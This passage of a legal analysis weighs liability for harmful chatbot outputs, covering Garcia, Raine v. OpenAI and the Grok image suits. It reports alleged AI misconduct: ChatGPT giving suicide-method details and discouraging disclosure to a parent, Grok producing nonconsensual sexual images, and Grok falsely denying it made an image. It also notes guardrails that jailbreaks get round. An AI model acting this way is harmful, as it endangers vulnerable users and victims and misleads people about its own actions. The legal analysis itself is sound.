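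A claim for failure to warn depends on whether a warning would have prevented the harm. A notice that a chatbot no longer refuses certain requests might lead a parent to delete the chatbot, but it would not protect a stranger whom the chatbot threatens in public.

### What Garcia treated as a product

Product liability law developed around physical goods. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, but American judges mostly have to decide from older cases. The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer, the 14-year-old in that case, had spent months talking to chatbots that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google.

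Florida's rule on strict liability gives cars, water heaters and chairs as examples of products but does not define the term. Judge Anne Conway noted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products, citing James v. Meow Media among other cases. She also relied on a 2022 Florida ruling about Lyft's app, which had allegedly distracted a driver who then hit someone. The trial court in that case treated the app as a product because the complaint concerned how the app worked, not any idea it expressed.

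Conway applied the same distinction, treating Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned "ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained that the company did not confirm users' ages, gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and programmed its characters with human mannerisms such as stuttering.

A system prompt can fall on either side of the line between design and ideas. The instruction for Grok to reply "just like a human" closely resembles the mannerisms at issue in Garcia. An instruction to accept a particular claim about South Africa, which is how Grok's replies described its prompt in May 2025, is mostly about an idea. Conway made it easier for plaintiffs to base design claims on harmful conversations by reasoning that Sewell's were possible only because of the alleged design defects.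 A provider could fairly object that every reply results from some design choice, so this reasoning might turn almost any complaint about words into a complaint about design.

Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she would not yet hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, because the company's lawyers had compared it to video games and social media without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who contrasted an algorithm that carries out a person's decision to exclude a message with an AI tool that determines what is hateful, where no person may have chosen what to express.

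This distinction could help a provider that changes its instructions deliberately. If a company tells its chatbot to favour one side of a political argument, a person has chosen the message. A more specific instruction strengthens the provider's free speech argument, but it is also better evidence of what the provider expected. If old text returns to the instructions by accident, the provider has a much weaker argument that the text is anyone's expression.

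The judge also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component, the underlying model. That theory is harder to apply when a business edits only its own instructions, because the model's developer can argue that the component did not change.

The title of Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* overstates the ruling, in which one federal trial judge, Conway, interpreted Florida law on a motion to dismiss. Goldman suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. Conway refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal early, and the case then settled, as did related suits. Rinkerman reports that the parties in Montoya, a case brought by a Colorado family, told the court on 6 January 2026 that they had an agreement in principle.

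### The old instructions as the safer design

In an ordinary design-defect case, the plaintiff's expert proposes a safer ladder or car, and the manufacturer replies that it would have cost too much or would not have worked. When a developer has changed a chatbot's system prompt, the plaintiff can point to the earlier prompt, which the same company ran on the same model for the same users and could have restored for almost nothing. The federal rule that excludes evidence of later repairs does not bar this evidence, because the old instructions came before the injury.

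The plaintiff must still show, most obviously by rerunning the conversation on both versions, that the old one would probably have prevented this injury.

A plaintiff could propose, as the alternative design, Grok's July 2025 prompt without the three lines that xAI blamed for the harmful outputs, instead of the whole old prompt. xAI could not then object that restoring the old prompt would have lost unrelated improvements.

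An accidental change is even harder for the provider to defend. xAI would have trouble arguing that the instructions its code update restored were beneficial, because it had already decided to stop using them. A plaintiff might also call the restored instructions a manufacturing defect, since they made the chatbot depart from the design xAI intended. The jury would then not weigh risks and benefits. This argument seems untested for chatbots, and a judge might reject it because courts usually think of a manufacturing defect as one bad unit among many good ones, while a software error can reach every user.

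Courts traditionally judge a product as it was when it left the seller's hands, but a provider can alter a chatbot after release, even between two messages in the same conversation. The sensible course is to judge the version that produced the harmful reply, which makes the provider's records of each edit essential.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Their amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed by Edelson PC, makes the fullest argument yet that a company made its chatbot defective by loosening its rules. The Raines allege that ChatGPT gave Adam detailed information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a note. They quote three versions of OpenAI's written guidelines.

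| Date | OpenAI's guidelines on self-harm, as the Raines quote or describe them |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, with a reply such as "I can't answer that" |
| 8 May 2024 | Let users "feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support and give crisis resources where applicable; do not "change or quit the conversation"; do not encourage or enable self-harm |
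| 12 February 2025 | Self-harm is no longer on the list of disallowed content; take extra care and "try to prevent imminent real-world harm"; "never change or quit the conversation"; do not encourage or enable self-harm |

OpenAI launched GPT-4o five days after the second version of its instructions. Adam began using ChatGPT regularly that September. His parents say that after the third version, his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, and that messages containing language about self-harm increased tenfold. They argue that ChatGPT was defective under both of California's tests. They cite two safer alternatives, the old refusal rule and the firm refusals OpenAI still used for copyrighted material.

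The 2022 rule is weaker evidence than it first appears. TIME describes it as part of the guidelines for training ChatGPT, so the Raines' complaint is not strictly about a configuration change. A change to training guidelines affects users only after the company trains a model on it. The Raines will need to show which guidelines shaped the model Adam used, and that the 2022 rule would have worked in GPT-4o. Someone suing over an edited system prompt would have less to prove, because the provider would already have run both versions on the same model.

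The complaint also dates the end of the refusal rule inconsistently, to May 2024 in most places but to February 2025 in the design-defect claim. If the May date is right, Adam's regular use began after the rule had ended, so the rise in his messages the next spring cannot be used to measure the effect of removing it. His worsening illness could also have caused that rise. The Raines describe the 2022 rule as forbidding any discussion of suicide, but the text they quote covers only content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm.

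OpenAI can add that every later version of its guidelines still prohibited encouraging or enabling self-harm, so the replies the Raines quote seem to violate them. The Raines answer that the instruction never to leave the conversation made the prohibition unworkable. If ChatGPT failed to follow a good rule, it may still have been defective, but restoring the 2022 text would be a less convincing fix.

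The allegations about OpenAI's monitoring are stronger. According to the complaint, its systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, but nothing ended the conversation or brought in a person. The Raines also cite tests on requests for self-harm instructions, in which GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on single questions but 73.5 per cent in longer dialogues. Automatically ending a conversation after repeated flags would be an alternative design that does not depend on the 2022 rule.

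OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and said the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It added that Adam had told ChatGPT he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. TechSpot reports that the company also blamed his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" and cited terms of service that prohibit asking for advice about suicide. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the original complaint quoted selectively from the chats.

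Adam's history is relevant to causation, but his parents only need to show that the design was a substantial factor in his death. The referrals to help are important evidence, although a crisis number does not make detailed information about methods safe. The argument from the terms of service is the weakest, because a company that forbids a use has foreseen it, and product law generally expects designers to account for foreseeable misuse.

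Raine still appears to be pending, with no published ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product. Many similar suits have followed. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 of them and put them on hold until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicidal thoughts (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that four more suits, filed in October, should join the group. The proceeding is officially named *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026), but the name is not a ruling that ChatGPT is a product. Coordination means only that the suits share enough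 questions for one judge to manage them.

### When the change also helped people

OpenAI could argue that it loosened the rule because a flat refusal abandons a person in distress, whereas a sympathetic reply keeps them talking and may lead them to a helpline. Under California's test, jurors consider the harm that an alternative design would do to consumers. Here the alternative is the old rule, so they would have to count the people it would have turned away, even though those people, unlike the Raines, are not in court.

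This defence defeats any argument that the earlier version must be safer because it was stricter, but it does not establish that the new version was the best one available. A provider could keep the sympathetic tone, refuse to give information about suicide methods and refer the user to a person when warning signs accumulate. The Raines cite a letter from clinicians recommending that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by stating that it is not human and directing the user to people who can help. The letter dates from September 2025, after Adam's death, so it is better evidence of what is possible than of what OpenAI should have known.

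The choice of comparison matters, as some invented figures show. Suppose a chatbot's old instructions cause it to refuse 1,000 harmless medical questions a day. New instructions cut this to 100 but produce one dangerous reply a day. The provider can argue that 900 more people get a useful answer for every dangerous reply, and a jury might accept that. Now suppose a third version would refuse 150 harmless questions a day but produce only one dangerous reply every 20 days. Over 20 days, the provider's version would refuse 1,000 fewer harmless questions than the third version but give 19 more dangerous replies, which is much harder to defend.

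The benefits must also go to someone other than the company. The Raines allege that OpenAI wanted longer conversations. Longer conversations may increase revenue, but a jury should give them little weight unless users gained something from them. The same problem applies to the instruction for Grok to keep exchanges engaging. Many people enjoy a blunt or funny chatbot, so xAI could claim that Grok's bluntness and humor were a real benefit to users. The dispute would then be about whether Grok could have been blunt without copying hate speech.

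Sometimes nobody can separate the benefit of a chatbot's answer from its danger. A nurse and a poisoner may ask the same question about a dose. If the provider thought carefully before letting the chatbot answer, it should often win a defect claim.

Relying on old instructions might also discourage providers from launching cautiously. A company that starts with strict rules and relaxes them creates evidence against itself, while one that was lax from the beginning has no earlier version for a plaintiff to cite. This concern has some merit, but a lax company doesn't escape liability, because a plaintiff can use a competitor's stricter design as the alternative. It also has to pay for the injuries that caution would have prevented.

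### Bystanders and the Florida suits

Someone who never used the chatbot can also bring a product claim. As Conway noted, Florida's Supreme Court extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in a 1976 case about a Caterpillar machine. That rule matters to the families suing over the Florida State University shooting because their relatives were not the ones talking to ChatGPT.

Law360 reports that OpenAI's defence is that it could not have known of the gunman's plan. That defence is weaker against a design claim than against a claim that OpenAI should have called the police. For a manufacturer to be liable for a design, misuse of the product must be foreseeable, but the manufacturer need not know which customer will misuse it. The plaintiffs would still have to identify a safer design that would probably have prevented the shooting, and OpenAI would argue that a deliberate crime broke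 the causal link between its design and the deaths. The law on product warnings doesn't help the plaintiffs much, since a warning on ChatGPT would have reached only the gunman.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026 in *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global*, and eight other states filed suits raising similar concerns in October. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that ChatGPT was safe. The states cite ChatGPT's design as evidence, pointing to guardrails that users can easily get round and to flattery and imitated emotion that allegedly make people dependent. A state that proves deception does not need a ruling that ChatGPT is a product.

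### The Los Angeles social media verdict

Suits against social networks have progressed further in court than suits against chatbots, and they suggest that design claims can succeed even where strict liability fails. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the product liability claims against Meta, Google and other companies but let the plaintiffs' negligence claims proceed. The federal judge in the parallel cases allowed product claims about particular functions of the same services. Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) presents *Garcia* as extending the federal approach to chatbots.

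The first Los Angeles trial ended in March 2026, when the jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in how they designed or ran their services and in failing to warn of the dangers. It awarded $6 million, half of it punitive, to a young woman who had used the services since childhood. Jurors were evidently willing to blame features such as endless scrolling for a psychological injury. But the verdict rests on negligence, so it is not authority for treating software as a product.

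Meta has challenged the verdict, arguing that Section 230 protects it because the harm came from what other users had posted. An appeals court might agree, and the verdict would then do little to help people suing social networks. It could still help people suing a chatbot provider, because the provider's own system wrote the harmful words.

### Injury to reputation

Grok's best-documented failures were hateful and false posts, and product liability offers little to the people they offended or defamed. It normally covers bodily injury, property damage, and the losses that result from either, so it would not normally help a schoolteacher whom a chatbot falsely calls a convicted fraudster.

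She could not solve the problem by calling the falsehood a design defect. Gertz requires some fault, while strict liability requires none. A judge would therefore probably see a product claim over a damaged reputation as an attempt to avoid defamation's rules, like Jerry Falwell's suit for emotional distress.

The plaintiffs reply that negligent design is a separate wrong, which the provider commits when it releases the chatbot, not when the chatbot writes a particular sentence. Courts have accepted this kind of argument in cases of physical injury. In Lemmon v. Snap, which Quinn Emanuel cites, parents blamed a fatal car crash on a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The Ninth Circuit held in 2021 that Section 230 did not bar their claim, because it concerned Snap's own design rather than anything a user had published.

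For the teacher, negligent design is more useful as a way of proving fault within a defamation suit, as Eugene Volokh proposed.

One edit can give the same person both a defamation claim and a design claim. Suppose a provider deletes an instruction to check accusations against a reliable source. Its chatbot then falsely tells a neighbourhood group that a named shopkeeper abuses children, and someone who reads this breaks the shopkeeper's arm. The shopkeeper could sue in defamation for his lost reputation and customers. For the broken arm, he could claim negligent design, or strict liability if the court accepts that the chatbot is a product. In either claim, he could offer the deleted instruction as the safer alternative. The provider would answer that the danger came from an idea the chatbot expressed, which Conway refused to treat as a product in Character.AI's case.

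## Who is responsible when a user or an employee also contributed?

Suppose the chatbot made its false accusation in reply to a user's leading question, and a reader then attacked the shopkeeper and broke his arm. American law can hold the provider, the user and the reader all responsible, because an injury can have several legal causes. The provider escapes liability only if someone else's act fell outside the danger its own carelessness created, although other people's fault may reduce the damages it pays.

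### Several causes of one injury

Carelessness is a factual cause of an injury if the injury would not have happened without it, even if something else was the main cause. If the provider would have prevented the shopkeeper's broken arm by keeping its instruction to check accusations, and the reader would have prevented it by staying at home, then both of them caused it.

Some states, including California and New York, instead ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Baldocchi (2026), in *Defective by Design*, discusses this test in connection with Grok's images. The test usually leads to the same result, but it helps the plaintiff when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. If two companies' chatbots separately call a teacher a fraudster, and her school would have dismissed her over either statement, neither company can avoid liability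 by blaming the other.

An intervening cause is an act by another person, after the defendant's carelessness, that helps cause the injury. It relieves the defendant of liability only if it falls outside the risks that made the defendant careless. In Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting (1980), a driver who had neglected to take his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into a roadworks site in New York, badly injuring a worker. The state's highest court held that a jury could blame the contractor for not putting up a proper barrier, because the barrier should have guarded against cars leaving the road, even when the driver was at fault.

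The same reasoning can apply when the later act is a crime, though courts are more cautious, as in James v. Meow Media. If a provider removes a filter against sexual images of real people and users then ask for such images, their requests do not break the chain of causation, because they are the misuse that the filter existed to stop. If a user shows an edited photograph to a guard to get into an office and steal a laptop, the theft is probably outside the risk that the filter was meant to reduce.

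### Dividing the damages

In most negligence cases with several wrongdoers, the jury assigns each a percentage of the fault. States differ on how much the injured person can then collect from each defendant. Under joint and several liability, the injured person can collect the whole award from any defendant, who may then try to recover the others' shares. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. California combines the two, applying joint liability to financial losses and several liability to non-financial losses such as distress.

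Suppose a jury awards a woman $20,000 for lost earnings and $80,000 for distress, and assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the user who requested an image of her and 40 per cent to the provider. Under joint and several liability, the provider could owe the full $100,000. Under several liability it would owe $40,000, and under California's rule $52,000. The difference matters because the user may be anonymous or have no money.

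Juries may find it odd to compare the fault of a careless company with that of a user who meant to do harm. Florida's Supreme Court has refused to let a careless defendant shift part of the damages to an intentional wrongdoer. That rule makes sense when the defendant was supposed to guard against the wrong, because otherwise the defendant would pay less when the foreseeable crime was worse. Other states allow the comparison, so a careless provider there could pay for only a small part of the victim's distress.

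A user who provokes the chatbot and then sues over the result has a weaker claim. His own fault reduces his damages, most states bar his claim if he was mostly to blame, and a few, including Virginia and Maryland, traditionally bar it for any fault. In a defamation case, the provider can also argue that he consented to the statement by asking for it. But his provocation doesn't count against the shopkeeper or anyone else the chatbot harms.

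Responsibility also depends on how the user provoked the output. A user who asks an ordinary question has done nothing wrong. Asking for abuse puts the user at fault, but a provider that told its chatbot to match the tone of a thread, as xAI did in July 2025, made such requests more dangerous. The provider's argument for blaming the user is strongest when the user invented an elaborate "jailbreak", a prompt designed to defeat the safeguards. That argument weakens once people share the jailbreak openly and the provider doesn't block it.

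### How Grok's image tools changed

The suits over sexualised images that Grok made in late 2025 and early 2026 are the main test of these rules, because users asked for the images. The dates below come from Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) in Doe v. X.AI and the City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) in a separate consumer protection suit.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | xAI launches Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode for sexual content |
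| About 7 August | xAI makes the generator free to all its users |
| About 17 November | Grok 4.1 brings wider image generation and editing |
| 24 December | Any X user can now tag Grok under a post and have it edit the picture; previously this was for paying subscribers |
| 8 January 2026 | xAI limits image features on X to paying subscribers again |
| 15 January | xAI announces that Grok will stop editing real people into revealing clothing, but only in some places |

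Grok 4.1 was a new version of the model, while opening the editing tool to everyone was closer to a configuration change. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok then made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times, which counted only images of women, estimated at least 1.8 million.

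xAI will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen this. On 15 August 2025, fifteen groups asked officials to investigate Grok Imagine, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026). At the time it was a separate app that put some friction in the way of using real photographs. On 31 December, as the trend spread, Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini. He could consent to a picture of himself, so the post doesn't prove that he approved of the rest, but it does make it difficult to say that the company was unaware.

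The wording of Grok's instructions is less conclusive. Berger Montague quote a line in a published system prompt telling Grok that, unless instructed otherwise, "you have no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". A separate safety prompt prohibited sexual material involving children but, they say, did not mention fake images of adult women. The complaint does not show that xAI added the line shortly before the surge, or that this prompt, written for a version of the chatbot, controlled what the image generator would draw.

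### Doe v. X.AI and Ashley St. Clair

The first plaintiff in Doe, a woman in South Carolina, posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on 2 January 2026. The next morning she found that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. She complained to X repeatedly, and it removed the picture on the third day, after more than 100 people had seen it. She lost about five hours of unpaid work. When she complained to Grok, it denied making the image and claimed to have no image tools, which is another reason not to rely on what a chatbot says about its own actions.

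Berger Montague lists safeguards that it says other companies use, including filters on requests, adversarial testing before release and software that checks each finished picture. For each one, it alleges that the images "would never have been created" if xAI had used it properly. That claim is too strong for any single safeguard, because every safeguard misses some cases. The plaintiff only has to show that a reasonable set of safeguards would probably have stopped the image of her, and a plain request to undress a woman in an ordinary photograph is about the easiest kind for a filter to catch.

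The suit had four plaintiffs by the summer, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake* (2026). Three are X users who found altered pictures of themselves in the first five days of January. The fourth says her father used Grok to make abusive images from her childhood photographs, and he did not share them on X. xAI has a stronger argument about intervening crime in her case, because Grok published the images of the other three. But she can still argue that she was injured when Grok made the images.

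The September ruling reported by Law360 kept the case in California but did not decide who was at fault. The Tennessee teenagers' suit that Miller describes raises similar questions about images of minors. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports another proposed class action, which alleges that xAI uses such outputs to train Grok further. If the plaintiffs prove this, xAI could no longer attribute the content entirely to the users who requested it.

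The claim by Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, depends less on what xAI should have predicted. She sued in New York on 15 January 2026, and the case moved to federal court almost immediately, according to her lawyers in C.A. Goldberg's *Filed* (2026). Baldocchi recounts her allegation that Grok promised to stop sexualising her and then produced many more images. A chatbot's promise may not bind the company, but if her complaints also reached employees who could have blocked requests about her, those employees had reason to expect what later users did.

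So far, her case has mostly been about where it should be heard. In July a New York judge refused to delay its transfer to Texas (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images*, 2026). xAI is also suing her in Texas, alleging that she breached its terms by suing in New York (Law360, *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*).

### Jess Asato's claim in London

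Jess Asato, a British Labour MP, filed a High Court claim on 3 June 2026. She says users prompted Grok to make sexualised pictures of her and a video suggesting a sexual assault. *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers for what Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the claim as the first high-profile British test of whether an AI developer is directly liable for what its tool generates. Asato is suing for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law, rather than negligence.

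xAI's written defence is dated 29 October. According to Claims Journal's *Musk’s SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker’s Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), it argues that the company did not break data protection law, partly because it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". It says it removed the images that breached its terms, including the video. It argues that sensible viewers would recognise the remaining ones as fictitious, so Asato had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them.

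Asato replied that xAI wants "to have it both ways". She says the company admits that it "rewrote user requests to add its own graphic details" and published the results from an account it controls. Many image generators rewrite requests, because a longer description tends to produce a better picture. If a user types six words and xAI's software expands them into a paragraph, the company may have determined much of the picture even if it did not determine the prompt.

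The records of each request should largely settle how much responsibility the user bears. xAI's defence that the user is to blame looks stronger if the user's words already contained the sexual content and the software only added lighting and background, and much weaker if the software made a mild request explicit. Either way, the defence is incomplete, because a user who asks for an unlawful picture does not force the company to make it.

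The argument about obvious fakes is also limited because English courts have held that information can be private even if it is false, though that does not mean every invented picture discloses something private. Asato wants damages, an acknowledgement that she was wronged and an order for permanent technical measures to stop Grok from making manipulated images of her. xAI denies that she is entitled to the order. If xAI built a filter good enough to satisfy the order, that would also be evidence that it could have built one earlier.

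### xAI's suit against a user

In July 2026, xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man, alleging that he used Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Police had already arrested him on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The company wants damages and a permanent order against him (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what*). It relies on an indemnity clause in its terms of service, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). Under such a clause, the user promises to cover the company's losses if the user's conduct gets it sued.

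xAI says its rules expressly prohibit undressing real people in pictures, and that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made reports that led to at least 244 arrests. Those figures help to show that it acts against users it catches. They also show how often people misuse the tool, so a jury could ask why more of the effort did not go into stopping the images before Grok made them. Techdirt objects that xAI is suing a man for using a tool in a way the company enabled.

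The indemnity cannot reduce what xAI owes a victim, because the victim never agreed to it. At most, it lets xAI seek the money from Harwood afterwards, and few individuals could pay. A court may also refuse to enforce it. Texas courts, for example, enforce an indemnity for a company's own negligence only if the contract states this specifically and conspicuously.

Users may also not have agreed to the terms. In August 2026 a federal judge in California held that Grok's sign-up page and chat screen had not given one user clear enough notice to form a contract (PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* (2026)). The ruling concerned where a privacy suit should be heard, and other users may have seen different screens. xAI points out that three judges in the same district have enforced X's terms.

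### The states and "spicy mode"

Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under state consumer protection laws on 23 November 2026. Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* that Virginia's complaint alleges the companies removed standard safeguards and sold a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity, so that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". The complaint cites published instructions telling Grok to "assume good intent" and not to treat words such as "teenage" as necessarily meaning a minor. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, an injunction and the profits.

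xAI replied that "bad actors" had found ways to misuse the tool and that it acted promptly to tighten its protections. Even if that is accurate, it does not answer the whole complaint. The states also accuse the companies of misleading the public about their safeguards, and a false statement about a filter is the company's own act, whoever typed the requests. Virginia says that the January restrictions left the same images available through a separate app and website. Reuters found in early February that Grok was still making sexualised pictures even after testers warned it that the subjects had not consented, as Claims Journal notes.

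The allegation of a deliberate strategy matters more for causation. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports Virginia's claim that Musk led a decision to use sexual content to set Grok apart and make money. If internal messages support this claim, a court could hardly treat users' requests as an unexpected break in the chain of causation. Virginia also cites xAI's early advertising of Grok's "rebellious streak", but this is much weaker evidence because a company can advertise a rude chatbot without planning for it to generate nonconsensual sexual images.

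Other officials had already accepted that responsibility can be shared. In January, 35 attorneys general acknowledged that third parties were involved in making the images but said that Grok's design deserved special attention, according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. Baltimore went further in March, arguing that Grok produces sexual images from so little prompting that it is their creator. Minnesota's ban on undressing tools puts the duty on companies. A federal trial judge twice refused to block the ban, most recently on 4 September (Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026)), but an appeals court then blocked it temporarily.

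### An employee who edits without permission

An employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of employment, even if the employer was careful. Breaking a rule does not by itself take an employee outside that scope, so a driver who speeds against company policy while delivering parcels is still within it. Under the American Law Institute's summary of agency law, an employee leaves the scope when he pursues an independent course of conduct that he does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

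The February 2025 edit was probably within the scope of employment, since xAI's co-founder said that the employee thought it would help. xAI has not disclosed who made the 14 May edit or why. If an engineer made it out of a sincere belief that Grok should accept a claim about South Africa, the engineer was arguably trying to improve the product, however badly. xAI would have a better argument that the edit fell outside the scope of employment if the engineer wanted to use the company's audience for a private campaign or to embarrass the company.

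Some courts hold an employer liable even when the employee was not trying to serve the employer. In Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States (1968), a drunken Coast Guard sailor returning to his ship at night turned some wheels on the wall of a dry dock, which let in water and damaged the dock. The federal appeals court in New York held the government liable because damage by sailors going to and from a ship is a risk of running one. Unauthorised edits are likewise a risk of employing people who can change a chatbot's instructions.

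xAI could cite a 1995 decision in which California's Supreme Court refused to hold a hospital liable for a technician's sexual assault on a patient. The job had given him the opportunity, but his motive was purely personal. The difference is that editing prompts was presumably part of somebody's work at xAI, whereas assaulting patients is no part of a technician's. Bushey seems closer, unless the person who made the May edit had no business touching the prompt.

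If an edit is within the scope of employment, a court can also attribute the employee's knowledge to the company. In Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a newspaper publisher whose reporter had knowingly invented details about a family, although nobody had shown that his editors knew. A provider could similarly be liable to a public figure if an employee knowingly added a lie about that person to the system prompt. Punitive damages are harder to get. California generally requires that an officer, director or managing agent of the company took part in the wrongdoing, approved it or knowingly employed a dangerous person.

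Whatever the employee's motive, the provider may itself have been negligent in controlling access to the live prompt. This second claim would depend on who could edit the prompt, whether the software required a second person's approval, and whether anyone got an alert at 3:15 in the morning. It would apply even if the editor was a contractor or an intruder. A jury would want to know whether xAI's review process was hard to get around or whether the editor could simply skip it.

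The May posts probably gave nobody a legal claim, because they concerned a country's politics and not an identifiable person. If the line had instead accused a named farmer of murder, he would have had two ways to seek damages from xAI. xAI could not have defeated either claim by calling the edit "unauthorised".

### A business that writes its own instructions

A shop or bank that puts its own system prompt on another company's model is normally the first target of a claim, because its name is on the chatbot. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind American courts, but they are unlikely to be more lenient toward companies.

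The business should bear most of the blame if its own instruction caused the harm, such as an instruction to disparage a rival. The model's maker is a better target for a lawsuit if the business's prompt was sensible and the model still generated a false accusation of a crime, or if the maker updated the model and an instruction stopped working. Both may be liable if the maker knew that its model did not follow a common safety instruction and the business never tested that instruction.

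Product liability law has a similar rule for components. A company that supplies a sound component is generally not liable for what somebody else builds with it, unless the company takes a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product and the integration causes the defect. Selling access to a model through a standard interface is probably not substantial participation, but helping a bank write and test its prompt might be.

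Contracts between a model's maker and the business using the model usually favour the maker. Standard terms commonly make the business responsible for its application and require it to follow a usage policy. They also commonly disclaim any promise that outputs are accurate and cap the maker's liability, often at about a year's fees. Several makers promise to defend business customers against copyright claims, but usually not against claims for defamation or injury. Large customers can negotiate better terms.

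These contracts determine who finally pays but don't limit whom the victim can sue. If a small shop's chatbot causes a $2 million injury and the shop goes bankrupt, the victim can still sue the model's maker for the maker's own fault, and the shop's promise to reimburse the maker is worth little. A business cannot show that the model was to blame unless it has kept its old prompts and knows which version of the model it used. The contract should therefore require notice of model changes and access to records.

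### Proving cause by running the chatbot again

To test whether an edit to the instructions caused a reply, an expert needs everything the model received: the system prompt, the earlier conversation, any search results, and the user's request before and after software rewrote it. The expert also needs the model version, the filters, and the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Logs should show when each edit took effect and who made it. The expert can then rerun the request with the old and new instructions.

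The same method can separate the user's contribution from the provider's. Suppose an expert gets these invented results for threats against a named person, in 1,000 runs of each combination:

| | Neutral thread | Hostile thread |
|---|---|---|
| Old instructions | 0 | 5 |
| New instructions | 1 | 60 |

Keeping the old instructions would have avoided about 55 of the 60 threats, or 92 per cent, even in a hostile thread. Under the new instructions, a neutral thread would have avoided 59 of them, or 98 per cent. The percentages add up to far more than 100 because most of the threats needed both causes. The experiment therefore shows that the provider and the hostile users each probably caused the threat. How the jury should divide the fault depends on how badly each behaved, which the experiment didn't measure.

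Random variation makes rare replies much harder to trace to a change in instructions. Suppose 1,000 runs under the old instructions produce one false accusation and 1,000 under the new produce three. If both versions were equally likely to make false accusations, the new one would still produce at least three of the four about 31 per cent of the time. If 100,000 runs of each produced 100 and 300 accusations, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation for the threefold difference.

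Setting the randomness to zero does not fully solve the problem, because replies can still vary slightly with how the servers process requests, and a model running without randomness may behave differently from the one the public used. The exact words will rarely recur, so the experts should agree beforehand on what counts as the same harm, such as any false claim that the plaintiff committed a crime. They should also have the replies graded by people who don't know which version produced each one.

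For Grok's images, account records may be more useful than rerunning the requests. If the person who requested a picture on 3 January was not a paying subscriber, he could not have used the tool on X before 24 December, which is good evidence that opening it to everyone caused that image. If he was already paying, the plaintiff would have to argue that the missing filters or the new model caused it. Experts cannot lawfully regenerate abuse images of children for a trial, so for those images they would have to test whether a filter would have stopped the recorded request before the tool produced a picture.

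All of this depends on evidence the provider controls, some of which, such as search results, can change within hours. Once a provider can reasonably expect a lawsuit, American law requires it to preserve relevant records. If records are permanently lost because the provider didn't take reasonable steps to preserve them, a federal judge can order measures to make up for the harm to the plaintiff's case. To tell the jury to assume that the lost records were unfavourable to the provider, the judge must first find that the provider meant to deprive the plaintiff of them.

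## How do European courts and product law treat false or harmful outputs?

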